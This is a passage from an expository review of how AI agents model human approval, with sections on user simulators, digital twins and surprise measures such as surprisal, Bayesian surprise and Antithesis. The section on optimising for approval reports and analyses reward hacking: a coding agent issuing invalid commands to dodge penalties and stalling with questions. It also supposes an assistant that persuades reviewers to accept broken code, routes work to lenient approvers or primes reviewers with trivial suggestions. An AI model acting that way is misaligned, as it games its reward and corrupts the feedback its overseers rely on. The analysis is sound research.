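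When it is impractical to submit work just to see whether it is accepted, Valdrighi and colleagues propose giving each unseen item a range of plausible acceptance probabilities and training against the worst case within that range. They prove an upper limit on the error in each round of retraining, which shrinks as the ranges narrow and as the filter hides fewer outcomes. In a simulation of lending, the method did almost as well as retraining with every outcome known. However, someone has to supply the ranges, and the guarantee is weak if the only range they can give is 0 to 1.

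### When the agent optimises for approval

So far the agent has used the model only to decide whether to submit a finished piece of work. It can also use the model to decide what to produce, by writing many versions and submitting the one with the highest predicted chance of acceptance.

Choosing the version with the highest predicted chance of acceptance makes the forecast too optimistic, even if the model's errors are random. Suppose an assistant writes ten versions of a change, each with a true acceptance chance of 70%, and the model's estimates scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 85%. With a hundred versions it will average about 95%, but the submitted change will still have a 70% chance. If the versions differ in quality, choosing the highest estimate does improve the true chance of acceptance, but the forecast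 is still too high. When the true chances also vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the version with the highest of ten estimates has a predicted chance of about 92% and a true chance of about 81%.

Forecast errors can do more damage when they follow a pattern. Pansuriya and colleagues found that descriptions and titles are among the strongest predictors of merging, so the easiest way for an agent to raise its forecast may be to rewrite the description and leave the code alone. They warn that their predictors are not causes, so the rewrite might not win over the reviewer. A best response to a clone of a human player can exploit the clone's errors in the same way.

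If better presentation does persuade the reviewer, the outcome may be worse. Suppose 70% of an assistant's changes work, and the reviewer accepts 90% of the working ones and 60% of the broken ones, for an overall acceptance rate of 81%. The assistant then learns to write such convincing descriptions that the reviewer accepts 90% of both kinds. Acceptance rises to 90%, but the code is no better, and the share of submissions that are both broken and accepted rises from 18% to 27%. An acceptance model trained on the new verdicts could still be perfectly calibrated.

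Language-model developers face this problem on a large scale, because they often train a language model to maximise the score given by a reward model, which is a model of human approval. Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on the reactions of real users, which avoids the errors of simulating them. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports two ways the agent learned to cheat.

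In the first case, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. In the second, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Users sometimes want such questions, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking, and its rate of editing began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this and changed the reward.

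This is a company's account of its own product, not a controlled experiment, but the examples are specific and plausible. Both tricks exploited the way Cursor turned users' behaviour into a score, and neither required the agent to fool anyone about the quality of its code. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the users are real, because people trying to finish their work will complain, whereas cheating on a simulated benchmark just raises the score. That seems right for faults that users notice, but it is less reassuring for those they miss, such as the ineffective speed fixes in Qi and colleagues' study.

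An agent could also raise its approval rate by choosing or influencing who approves its work. It might send its changes to the most lenient maintainer, or avoid independent review altogether, since the account that submits a change is often the one that merges it. In Al Awad and colleagues' data, a developer who had recently accepted suggestions was more likely to accept the next one, so an assistant rewarded for acceptances might offer several trivial suggestions before a doubtful one. It is unknown whether this would work, because the pattern may only reflect the developer's mood or the kind of task. None of these coding studies tested for manipulation.

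One response is to reward the agent for achieving the person's real goal rather than for winning approval, as assistance games do. The person's verdict is then evidence about what they want. In the example above, the assistant would get no reward for its convincing descriptions, because a broken change is no better for being accepted. The descriptions would also make acceptance useless as evidence that a change works. Before the assistant changed its style, an accepted change had a 78% chance of working. Afterwards it had a 70% chance, the same as an unreviewed change.

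To learn from verdicts in this way, the assistant needs to know how they relate to the goal, including how often the reviewer misses a defect. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means it can't work this out from the verdicts alone. If it assumed the reviewer never missed anything, it would again be maximising approval. The assistant therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the reviewer, such as running the software and measuring its speed. Even that evidence is incomplete, since the maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest turned down many changes that had passed every test.

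## How well do language models stand in for real users?

Collecting verdicts from real people is slow, and an agent that practises on them wastes their time with its early mistakes. Many developers therefore have a language model play the user. This type of partner model, called a user simulator, takes the conversation so far and generates a message that the user might send next. Developers can run the simulator repeatedly to estimate how likely a response is. If a simulated reviewer accepts a proposed change in 90 runs out of 100, the estimated chance of acceptance is 90%.

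### Building and using a simulator

Developers usually simulate a user by prompting an ordinary chat model to write as one. The prompt gives the model a goal, such as returning a lamp for a refund, and perhaps a persona, such as an impatient customer. Alternatively, developers can train a model on logs of real conversations to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's. This is behaviour cloning with messages as the actions. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) notes that trained simulators often replicate people better than prompted ones but are harder to adapt to new kinds of user.

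Developers mostly use simulators to test and train agents, but an agent can also use one to plan. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys "text world models", which take a possible action and predict the text that would follow, such as a web page, a program's output or a user's reply. An agent could draft three replies, simulate the user's response to each, and send the one with the best predicted result, much as AssistanceZero simulates the builder's next move.

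### What it means to resemble a user

A simulator can sound like a user, match the behaviour of a population, or predict one person's decision. Suppose a project's reviewers reject 30% of changes. A simulator that writes convincing comments but approves everything only sounds like them. One that rejects 30% of changes at random matches their overall rejection rate, but it can't help an assistant decide whether to submit a particular change, because it doesn't predict how a particular reviewer will respond to it. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) similarly distinguishes naturalness, coverage of a population and mimicry of a particular user.

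Sounding like a user seems to be the easiest of the three. *TRACER* (2026) describes a test in which judges saw two conversations based on the same user profile, one with a real user and one with a simulator, and had to pick the real one. They were right more than 98% of the time when a general-purpose language model played the user. With a small model trained to simulate users, they were right 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. But a simulator could pass this test and still agree to things that real people would refuse.

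### Simulated and real customers

Many tests of customer-service agents use τ-bench. In it, a simulated customer follows written instructions, such as to change a flight, and the agent acts on an airline's or a shop's database. A program then compares the final database with the expected one.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people across 165 tasks. They then ran the same agent, built on GPT-5.2, on the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time.

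The simulators made the agent's job easier. They tended to supply names, order numbers and dates all at once, while people gave them out gradually. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% for people. It also changed its approach more than twice as often as people, who might have complained instead.

Zhou and colleagues scored simulated customers out of 100 for their resemblance to real ones, combining six measures that covered the customers' behaviour, the agent's success rate and the customers' ratings of the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Four models fine-tuned to imitate people did no better, and the agent succeeded less often with them than with real people. The researchers think these models had trouble following complex instructions.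 When another simulator was told about the differences between simulated and real customers, its score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Of the conversations that the program marked as failures, people considered 70.6% successful, perhaps because the agent found a different solution or correctly refused a request that broke the rules. The success rates that the simulators inflated therefore measure performance on the benchmark, which is not the same as customer satisfaction.

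Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated users can either underestimate or overestimate how often an agent succeeds with people. They first ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o playing both the customer and the agent, and picked three tasks at each of six success rates, from 0% to 100%. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer in these 18 tasks. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time on average, close to the simulator's average of 50%, which was set by the choice of tasks. But across the six difficulty levels, the success rates with participants and with the simulator differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points. On the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people and never with the simulator. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time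 with the simulator, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

Part of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably due to how the researchers chose them. An agent that would succeed on a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so the agent could probably have completed some tasks in the 0% group with more attempts. This is a weaker explanation for the gap on the moderate tasks, although that result depends on only three tasks.

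The simulator also represented some people better than others. Among Americans, its average error was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded less often with the second group (39.4%) than with the first (50.6%).

Better language models have not closed the gap. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report that an agent built on GPT-5.5 succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when three frontier models played the customer, but 63.6% of the time with people. Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, some of the difference may come from the better agent. With simulators trained to stand in for users, the success rate was within 10.3 points of the human figure. These included the paper's own simulator, which was trained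 on 13 awkward habits, such as withholding preferences and changing requirements halfway through.

### The range of behaviour

A simulator can get the average right and still leave out whole groups of users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem using 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The researchers had 24 simulators pursue the same goals as the real users. A language model then described how each user, real or simulated, made requests, gave background, responded and so on. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across them, with zero meaning no difference.

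Two sets of real users differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulators differed from real users by 0.246 on coding (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 0.411 on writing (UserLM-8b, a small model whose training data overlapped with the test conversations). Gemini's simulated programmers rarely sent the terse, businesslike messages that real programmers send, and they added too many greetings and thanks. Choosing at random between Gemini and GPT-5.4 for each conversation reduced the coding gap to 0.226, about eight times the difference between real users.

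Some of the gap may come from the difference in assistants. The real users in WildChat talked to older OpenAI models, while the simulated users talked to a newer Qwen model. The real users might also have behaved differently with the Qwen model.

### Customers who don't buy

The people in the τ-bench studies were playing a role, so they had no reason of their own to give up on the purchase or the refund. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a partner for their adult child. Of these customers, 793 paid.

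Chen stopped a sample of the conversations at up to three points, gave a simulator the customer's profile and everything said so far, and compared its next message with the customer's actual reply. A language model assigned each message to one of five stages: resisting, exploring, engaging, considering or deciding. The table shows the share of messages in three of these stages.

| Customers and stage | Real messages | Simulated messages |
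|---|---|---|
| Non-buyers, resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Non-buyers, considering | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Non-buyers, deciding | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Buyers, resisting | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Buyers, considering | 33.7% | 46.6% |

Where a real customer wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked about the price. On average, the simulator placed non-buyers 0.40 stages too close to a purchase and buyers 0.09 stages too close. Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. The average error nearly vanished, but the simulator still placed non-buyers 0.10 stages too close to a purchase and now placed buyers 0.19 stages too far from one. A second language model, DeepSeek, made much the same errors as the original simulator.

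Chen concludes that the simulator learned to show reluctance but not which customers should show it. However, even a perfect forecast would produce some of this pattern. Suppose two customers have had identical conversations. One then writes "busy" and never buys, while the other asks the price and buys. The best possible forecast gives each reply a 50% chance. If we later sort the customers by who bought, that forecast will seem to overstate the non-buyer's interest and understate the buyer's. The study is therefore good evidence that ordinary simulators overstate interest, at least in this market, but weaker evidence that a better simulator could have identified the people who would leave.

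Some newer simulators push back more often than real users do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined WildChat conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulator built on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time after challenges and endorsements alike. On a smaller set of conversations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 pushed back after 50.0% of challenges, compared with 21.4% for real users.

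Luna's objections depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. It disputed 21% of the challenges that a language-model judge considered correct and 49% of those the judge considered incorrect. Real users disputed 19% and 24%, respectively. Luna sometimes disputed the belief it was supposed to hold. A simulated reviewer that objected mainly to errors might reject code with a bug but accept a change that duplicated someone else's work, although Peralta and colleagues found that real reviewers often reject changes for reasons like duplication.

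### Predicting choices in psychology experiments

Another approach is to train a language model on recorded human decisions. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 on 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. *Nature* published the journal version, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, in 2025.

Centaur predicts a person's next choice from the experiment's instructions and the person's earlier choices. For people outside the training data, its average surprisal was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for specialised psychological models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. In natural logarithms, this means Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% and 56% for the others. It also matched a population fairly well. When Binz and colleagues had it play a decision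 task on its own, some runs relied on habit, some planned ahead and some did both, as people do.

Results for new kinds of experiment were mixed. Centaur predicted choices well in a game with three options, although the similar games it had trained on had either two options or more than three. On logic questions based on the American law school admission test, its average surprisal was 1.65, better than Llama's 1.92. But if the questions kept the test's usual five options, a model that gave every option an equal chance would have scored 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

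Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that Centaur may have learned patterns in its training data rather than how to understand a task. When they replaced the instructions with "Please choose option A", it kept choosing the original experiment's correct answers. Jeffery Bowers, quoted in the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, objects that its short-term memory and reaction times are quite unlike a person's. His objection matters less here, because a partner model doesn't have to think like a person if its predictions are good. Liu and Ding's result is more worrying, because real collaborators constantly give instructions that no training set contains.

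### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model given information about one person so that it can answer as that person would. An early test used Twin-2K-500, a dataset of about 2,000 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions. The twins were 72% accurate, which researchers often report as 88% to adjust for people changing their own answers when they take the same survey twice.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with people from this dataset and compared their answers with their twins'. They scored accuracy by how close the two answers were, so on a scale from 1 to 7, an answer that is off by one point scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. The same language model scored 0.746 when given only basic facts such as age, income and politics, and 0.734 when given nothing about the person. Random answers scored 0.629. Giving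 the model hundreds of a person's answers therefore made it barely more accurate than giving it a short demographic description.

The twins were better than the demographic descriptions at telling people apart. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation with people's real answers was 0.20 for the twins and 0.15 for the demographic descriptions. A correlation of 0.20 is still weak, accounting for about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, so they tended to miss unusually strong opinions. Neither newer language models nor Centaur made better twins than GPT-4.1.

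*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly concluded that a model can achieve a low average error on personality questionnaires by staying close to the typical answer. Surveys differ from collaborative tasks, and a reviewer's past decisions on similar code may be more informative than general questions about personality. But these results give little reason to expect a language model to predict one reviewer's decisions from a personal profile alone.

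### When a refusal comes as a surprise

An agent that learns from agreeable simulators will tend to be too confident that people will agree. Suppose a coding assistant trains its acceptance model on simulated reviewers who reject 5% of its changes, while real reviewers reject 25%. The model predicts acceptance with 95% confidence, and a calibration check against more simulated verdicts would not reveal the error. With real reviewers, each rejection still carries 4.3 bits of surprisal, but rejections come five times as often as predicted because the simulator was wrong from the start, not because the reviewers changed. If rejections are independent, 47% of batches of ten changes will contain three or more, compared with the 1.2% the model predicts.

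An agent that plans with such a simulator can also choose the wrong action. In Chen's data, 45.3% of real customers' messages after a sales pitch were in the considering stage, compared with 75.2% of simulated ones. If a pitch were worth the risk of annoying the customer only when the chance of a considering-stage reply was above 60%, an agent relying on the simulator would make the pitch when it shouldn't.

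Some evidence suggests that a better simulator produces an agent that people prefer. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant with different simulators and had 283 people compare the results. The assistant trained with a prompted simulator won 51% of comparisons with the untrained original, so the training made no clear difference. The one trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58%. In automated tests, a larger fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant, but larger prompted ones did not. The study didn't measure how confident the assistants were that people would agree with them, so the effect on confidence remains an inference from the simulators' behaviour.

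## How is surprise measured?

An agent trained with agreeable simulated users will often meet refusals it considered unlikely. How surprising each refusal is depends on the measure used. Surprisal uses only the probability the agent assigned to the outcome. Other measures use the distance between prediction and outcome, the change in the agent's beliefs, or the strength of the belief that failed.

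*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 definitions of surprise that researchers use to study how brains respond to unexpected events, and sorts them into four groups by what each one measures.

| Kind of surprise | Question it answers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | How far was the outcome from the forecast, or how unlikely was it? | Prediction error, surprisal |
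| Information gain | How much did the outcome change the agent's beliefs? | Bayesian surprise |
| Confidence correction | How badly does the outcome clash with a belief the agent is committed to? | Confidence-corrected surprise |
| Change-point detection | Has the environment changed? | Bayes-factor surprise, which compares the agent's current belief with a fresh start |

Measures with different formulas can rank every event in the same order. For example, one minus the probability of an outcome always rises and falls with its surprisal, so no experiment can show which of the two a brain signal follows.

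### Distance between prediction and outcome

If an agent predicts a single value ŷ and then observes y, the simplest measure of surprise is the absolute error |y − ŷ|, or its square. If the agent expected a car to be 30 metres away and it is 24 metres away, the absolute error is 6 metres.

To measure the distance between two passages, a language model can turn each into an embedding, a list of numbers that places passages with similar meanings close together. *Surprising narrative events elicit convergent responses* (2025) used a language model to predict how two stories would continue, then measured how far each prediction's embedding was from the real text's. The distances correlated significantly with how surprised people reported being. A coding assistant could use the same method to compare a reviewer's comment with the one it predicted.

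Measuring surprise as the distance between prediction and outcome leaves out how uncertain the prediction was. An error of 6 metres is large if the agent's forecasts are usually within 2 metres, and ordinary if they are usually within 10. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that squared error and surprisal rank outcomes in the same order when the forecast is a bell curve of fixed width, but this no longer holds if the width varies. Distance is even less suitable when the forecast has two peaks. If a driver will turn either left or right and the agent predicts the average of the two paths, the error is zero only if the driver makes neither turn and goes straight ahead.

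### Surprisal and change of belief

Suppose a reviewer is either lenient and accepts 90% of changes, or strict and accepts 10%. One assistant has no idea which type the reviewer is, and another is 95% sure the reviewer is lenient. The reviewer then rejects a change.

The undecided assistant gave rejection a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, so its surprisal is 1 bit. The confident assistant gave it 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14, so its surprisal is 2.84 bits.

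Bayesian surprise measures how far the rejection moves each assistant's beliefs about the reviewer. The prior is the belief before the rejection and the posterior is the belief after it:

Bayesian surprise = Σ posterior(h) × log₂(posterior(h) / prior(h))

where the sum runs over the hypotheses h, here "lenient" and "strict". The undecided assistant's belief in leniency falls from 50% to 10%, which gives 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.53 bits. The confident assistant's belief falls from 95% to 68%, which also gives 0.53 bits. By this measure the rejection affected both assistants equally, although one of them had thought it much less likely.

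The match depends on the assistant being 95% sure at the start that the reviewer is lenient. An assistant that was 80% sure would have a Bayesian surprise of 0.82 bits, and one that was 99% sure would have only 0.15 bits. The 99% assistant assumes that the rejected change is one of the 10% that a lenient reviewer rejects, so it hardly revises its belief. Bayesian surprise can therefore be small even when an agent is wrong, if the agent was very confident beforehand.

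A third assistant is certain that the reviewer decides by flipping a coin. Its surprisal is 1 bit, the same as the undecided assistant's, but its Bayesian surprise is zero because the verdict doesn't change its beliefs. Surprisal can't distinguish an agent that doesn't yet know its reviewer from one that knows its reviewer is unpredictable. The difference affects what to do next, because seeing more verdicts would help only the undecided assistant.

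Researchers disagree about the order of the two distributions in Bayesian surprise. The formula above measures the posterior relative to the prior, as Dinparastdjadid and colleagues do. Modirshanechi and colleagues put the prior first, which changes the value of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. With the prior first, the undecided assistant has 0.74 bits of surprise and the confident one 0.33, so the undecided assistant is now clearly the more surprised. Two papers that report "Bayesian surprise" may therefore be reporting different quantities.

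### Unlikely events that surprise nobody

*Balancing New Against Old Information* (Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner, 2016) gives the example of parking at a shopping centre next to a green BMW with a particular number plate. The chance of finding that exact car there was tiny, but the driver would not be surprised, because they had not expected any other car in particular. If a red car was parked in the same space at work every morning, and one day the green BMW was there instead, the driver might well be surprised, whatever the BMW's number plate.

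If there are 10 million equally likely number plates, each one has a surprisal of 23 bits, while the rejection had a surprisal of only 2.84 bits for the confident assistant. Raw surprisal would therefore make the plate on every parked car far more surprising than the failure of a firm prediction. Bayesian surprise avoids this because seeing a plate doesn't change any belief of a driver who has no theory about number plates.

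The same problem arises whenever a partner has many possible actions. In the Minecraft building game, a model that spread its predictions evenly over 20,000 actions would register 14.3 bits of surprise at every step, so an agent with an alarm threshold of 4 bits would raise an alarm every time. The problem is worse for written comments, because even a reviewer's routine remark is one of countless possible sentences.

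One remedy is to subtract the forecast's entropy, which is the expected surprisal under the forecast, from the actual surprisal. For the number plates, both are 23 bits, so the difference is zero. The agent can also group outcomes into the categories that matter, for example by predicting whether a comment will approve the change, ask for tests or reject it, and ignoring the exact words.

### Correcting for confidence

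Faraji and colleagues argue that an event can be unexpected only to someone committed to a belief about what will happen. They measure commitment as the negative entropy of the belief, Σ prior(h) × log₂ prior(h). With two hypotheses, commitment ranges from −1 bit when the agent considers both equally likely to zero when it is certain of one.

Their measure compares the agent's belief with the conclusion of a naive observer, who considered all the hypotheses equally likely until the event happened:

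Confidence-corrected surprise = Σ prior(h) × log₂(prior(h) / naive(h))

Here naive(h) is the probability of the event under hypothesis h, divided by the sum of the event's probabilities under all the hypotheses. A naive observer who saw the rejection would think the reviewer is 10% likely to be lenient and 90% likely to be strict. For the undecided assistant, the formula gives 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) = 0.74 bits. For the confident assistant, it gives 0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.1) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.9) = 2.88 bits.

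| Belief before the rejection | Surprisal | Bayesian surprise | Confidence-corrected surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% lenient | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 95% lenient | 2.84 | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| 99% lenient | 3.21 | 0.15 | 3.21 |

Faraji and colleagues show that confidence-corrected surprise equals surprisal, plus Bayesian surprise with the prior first, plus commitment, minus a term that doesn't depend on what the agent believes. The last term is zero in this example. Confidence-corrected surprise is close to surprisal for the two confident assistants because Bayesian surprise and commitment nearly cancel. The 95% assistant's total is 2.84 + 0.33 − 0.29 = 2.88, and the undecided assistant's total is 1 + 0.74 − 1 = 0.74.

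Confidence-corrected surprise can differ between agents who give an event the same probability but hold different beliefs. In another of the paper's examples, four candidates compete to become chief executive. A committed colleague is 75% sure of the first candidate and gives the second the other 25%. An uninterested colleague gives all four the same chance. When the second candidate wins, both colleagues have a surprisal of 2 bits, because both had given this a probability of 25%. Their Bayesian surprise (posterior relative to prior) is also equal, but the committed colleague's confidence-corrected surprise is 1.19 bits higher.

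Dinparastdjadid and colleagues state that all the measures in their study, including surprisal, already capture confidence. They mean the confidence of a forecast. A forecast that puts most of its probability on a few outcomes leaves little for the others, so surprisal is high when one of the others happens. This doesn't really conflict with the example of the chief executive, because Faraji and colleagues mean commitment to an explanation, which a forecast may not reveal.

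An agent can also compute confidence-corrected surprise before it revises its beliefs, whereas Bayesian surprise requires the revised beliefs. Faraji and colleagues consider this important because brain signals linked to surprise appear within 400 milliseconds, and they think surprise controls learning rather than resulting from it. An artificial agent can use this measure to decide whether an event justifies a computationally demanding update before performing one.

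Awkwardly, the measure can assign surprise to an agent without expectations. If each hypothesis about the chief executive gives its candidate a 97% chance, the uninterested colleague still scores about 3 bits, and the score would rise if the announcement were more conclusive. The measure can also assign surprise to an irrelevant event. Suppose the assistant that is 95% sure of leniency sees the number plate of the reviewer's car, which is equally likely with either type of reviewer. The naive observer stays at 50/50, and the assistant's confidence-corrected surprise is 0.71 bits.

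The score also depends on which hypotheses the agent lists. Adding "decides by coin flip" as a third type raises the scores of all the other assistants by 0.58 bits, even if they assign it zero probability. The assistant that is certain the reviewer flips a coin scores 1.58 bits whether the reviewer accepts or rejects. Scores are therefore comparable only between agents, or moments, that share the same list.

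### Surprise in real traffic

Laboratory tasks usually have a few outcomes with known probabilities. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues wanted to measure surprise on real roads, where an agent has to learn what to expect. Waymo's driving model takes in the lanes, stop lines, traffic lights, and past movements of other road users. For each path a vehicle might take, it predicts the vehicle's position at every future moment, with a bell-shaped spread that widens for later moments. The weighted sum of these predictions across all paths is a distribution with several peaks. The researchers scored surprise separately for sideways and forward movements.

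Surprisal has two drawbacks here. A position on the road can take any value, so one has to divide the road into bins before each outcome has a probability. Making the bins ten times finer adds about 3.3 bits to every score, and the scores grow without limit as the bins shrink. Surprisal is also above zero for the most likely outcome unless that outcome was certain, but people in an earlier experiment that the paper cites reported no surprise when the most expected event occurred.

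The first new measure, Residual Information, compares the outcome with the likeliest one:

Residual Information = log(P(likeliest outcome) / P(actual outcome))

Residual Information is zero when the most likely outcome happens, and the bin size cancels out as the bins shrink. In the reviewer example, the confident assistant gave acceptance a probability of 0.86, so its Residual Information is log₂(0.86/0.14) = 2.62 bits. The undecided assistant scores zero, and so does a driver who thinks all number plates are equally likely. However, the measure can mislead when the most likely outcome isn't typical. If a reviewer writes "Looks good" 10% of the time and otherwise writes one of millions of different sentences, 90% of comments will score as highly surprising.

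The second new measure, Antithesis, compares an earlier forecast with a later one about the same future moment. It applies the formula for Bayesian surprise, but only to outcomes that meet two conditions:

- The earlier forecast made the outcome unexpected, in the sense that its surprisal was above the average for that forecast.
- The later forecast makes the outcome more likely than it was.

Dinparastdjadid and colleagues explain the idea with a car signalling on a motorway. The driver may be about to change lanes or may have forgotten to switch the indicator off. Evidence that shows which is true changes the forecast a great deal, so Bayesian surprise is high. But both possibilities were within expectations, so Antithesis is meant to be zero.

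In the reviewer example, Antithesis can compare each assistant's forecasts for the next verdict before and after the rejection. The undecided assistant's predicted chance of another rejection rises from 50% to 82%, but neither verdict was unexpected, so Antithesis is zero. The confident assistant's predicted chance rises from 14% to 36%, and Antithesis is 0.36 × log₂(0.36/0.14), or about 0.48 bits. Antithesis therefore differs between the two assistants, although their Bayesian surprise about the reviewer's type was the same.

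Comparing forecasts can also reveal a surprise sooner. When a car brakes hard, the model's forecast of where the car will be changes at once, while the car's current position is still close to what the model predicted.

The researchers applied surprisal, Bayesian surprise and the two new measures to two events recorded by Waymo cars. In one, a car suddenly cut in front of the vehicle on its left. In the other, a car stopped abruptly during a right turn, and the vehicle behind it had to react. For surprisal and Residual Information, they compared each position with a forecast made one second earlier. For the other two measures, they compared two forecasts of the same moment, 0.2 seconds ahead, that were made two seconds apart.

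Surprisal stayed above zero during ordinary driving, most visibly in the braking case. Antithesis was zero more often than Bayesian surprise was. When the two forecasts were further apart in time, Antithesis had higher peaks that began earlier. Changing how far ahead the forecasts extended had no consistent effect.

The researchers demonstrated the measures on two events, which they chose because they contained a surprising manoeuvre. The demonstration gives no false-alarm rate, and nobody asked the drivers or other people how surprised they were. The measures also don't show whether a surprise matters. As the paper points out, a car that stops unexpectedly on a parallel road may surprise a driver without affecting what the driver should do.

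### Later tests

*Comparing Waymo's 'Surprise'-Based Metrics with Classic Surrogate Safety Metrics* (Mao, 2026), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, tested Waymo's measures on many more events. Mao used drone recordings of motorway traffic to see how well each measure identified risky cut-ins. Mao also tested time headway, a conventional measure equal to the gap to the car in front divided by the following car's speed. Mao labelled a sample of cut-ins by hand and computed each measure's average precision, which is 1 if every risky event ranks above every harmless one.

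Time headway scored 0.982, Antithesis 0.949, Bayesian surprise 0.912 and Residual Information 0.781. Time headway's lead means little, because the labels partly depended on it. In one borderline case, Mao labelled a cut-in as critical because its headway of 2.7 seconds was below a limit of 3 seconds. The ranking of the surprise measures is more informative, and the two that compare forecasts scored higher than the one that scores a single position. But the labels record risk, and a manoeuvre can be surprising without being dangerous. Nine cut-ins triggered the surprise-based detector but not the headway rule, and in all nine the headway stayed above 3 seconds.

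Antithesis was also above zero more often than its design suggests. It was positive more than half the time during normal driving, with a median of 1.15. This is probably because Mao assumed that each vehicle would keep a constant velocity, whereas Waymo's learned model takes account of the road and the traffic. Errors in a forecast carry over into any measure of surprise based on it, so a crude forecast makes ordinary driving look surprising.

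*Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (Ding, Veer and colleagues, 2025) compares measures with human judgements of how interactive a scene is, not how surprising it is. The method alters one vehicle's path in a recorded scene, for example by replacing its past movements, and measures how much the forecasts for the other vehicles change. A large change means the vehicle could have surprised the others by acting differently. People chose the more interactive scene from pairs of scenes, and the researchers trained a model on these choices to rank the whole dataset.

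The best version of the method had a correlation of more than 0.82 with that ranking. It used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the probability in one forecast must move to turn it into the other. Ding and colleagues prefer this to the Kullback-Leibler divergence because the divergence ignores how far apart the predicted positions are. They did not test Residual Information or Antithesis. Their scores estimate how much a vehicle could have surprised other drivers, whether or not it did.

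## Does a large prediction error mean that something new has happened?

A measure of surprise shows how badly a forecast failed, but not why. Suppose again that a coding assistant predicts a 95% chance that a reviewer will accept a code change, and the reviewer rejects it. The rejection has at least six possible explanations, and most of them don't involve any change in the reviewer.

| Explanation | What it would mean here | What would support it |
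|---|---|---|
| Chance | The forecast was right, and this was one of the five rejections in a hundred | Later forecasts of 95% hold about 95% of the time |
| A slip | The reviewer misread the change or clicked the wrong button | The reviewer accepts the same change on a second look |
| A wrong belief about the goal | The reviewer has always cared more about simple code than about speed | Simplicity explains the earlier verdicts better than speed does |
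| A real change | The reviewer has recently become stricter | Changes like those that used to pass now fail |
| A missing factor | The project is in a release freeze, and the model has no input for that | Good and bad changes fail alike for a while, then the rejections stop |
| An overconfident model | The true chance of acceptance was 80% all along | Earlier forecasts of 95% also failed about 20% of the time |

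The assistant can check for overconfidence immediately by reviewing its earlier forecasts. If it made 40 forecasts at 95%, about two should have failed if its model was sound, and about eight if the true rate was 80%. Earlier verdicts can also reveal a wrong belief about the goal, but only if they include changes for which the two goals would lead to different verdicts. If every fast change so far was also simple, the assistant needs a verdict on one that is fast but complicated.

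A slip is harder to confirm. A reviewer who accepts the change on a second look may have made a mistake the first time, or may just be inconsistent, like the maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The written record may not show which, since Peralta and colleagues found many rejections with no discernible reason.

### How size and repetition count

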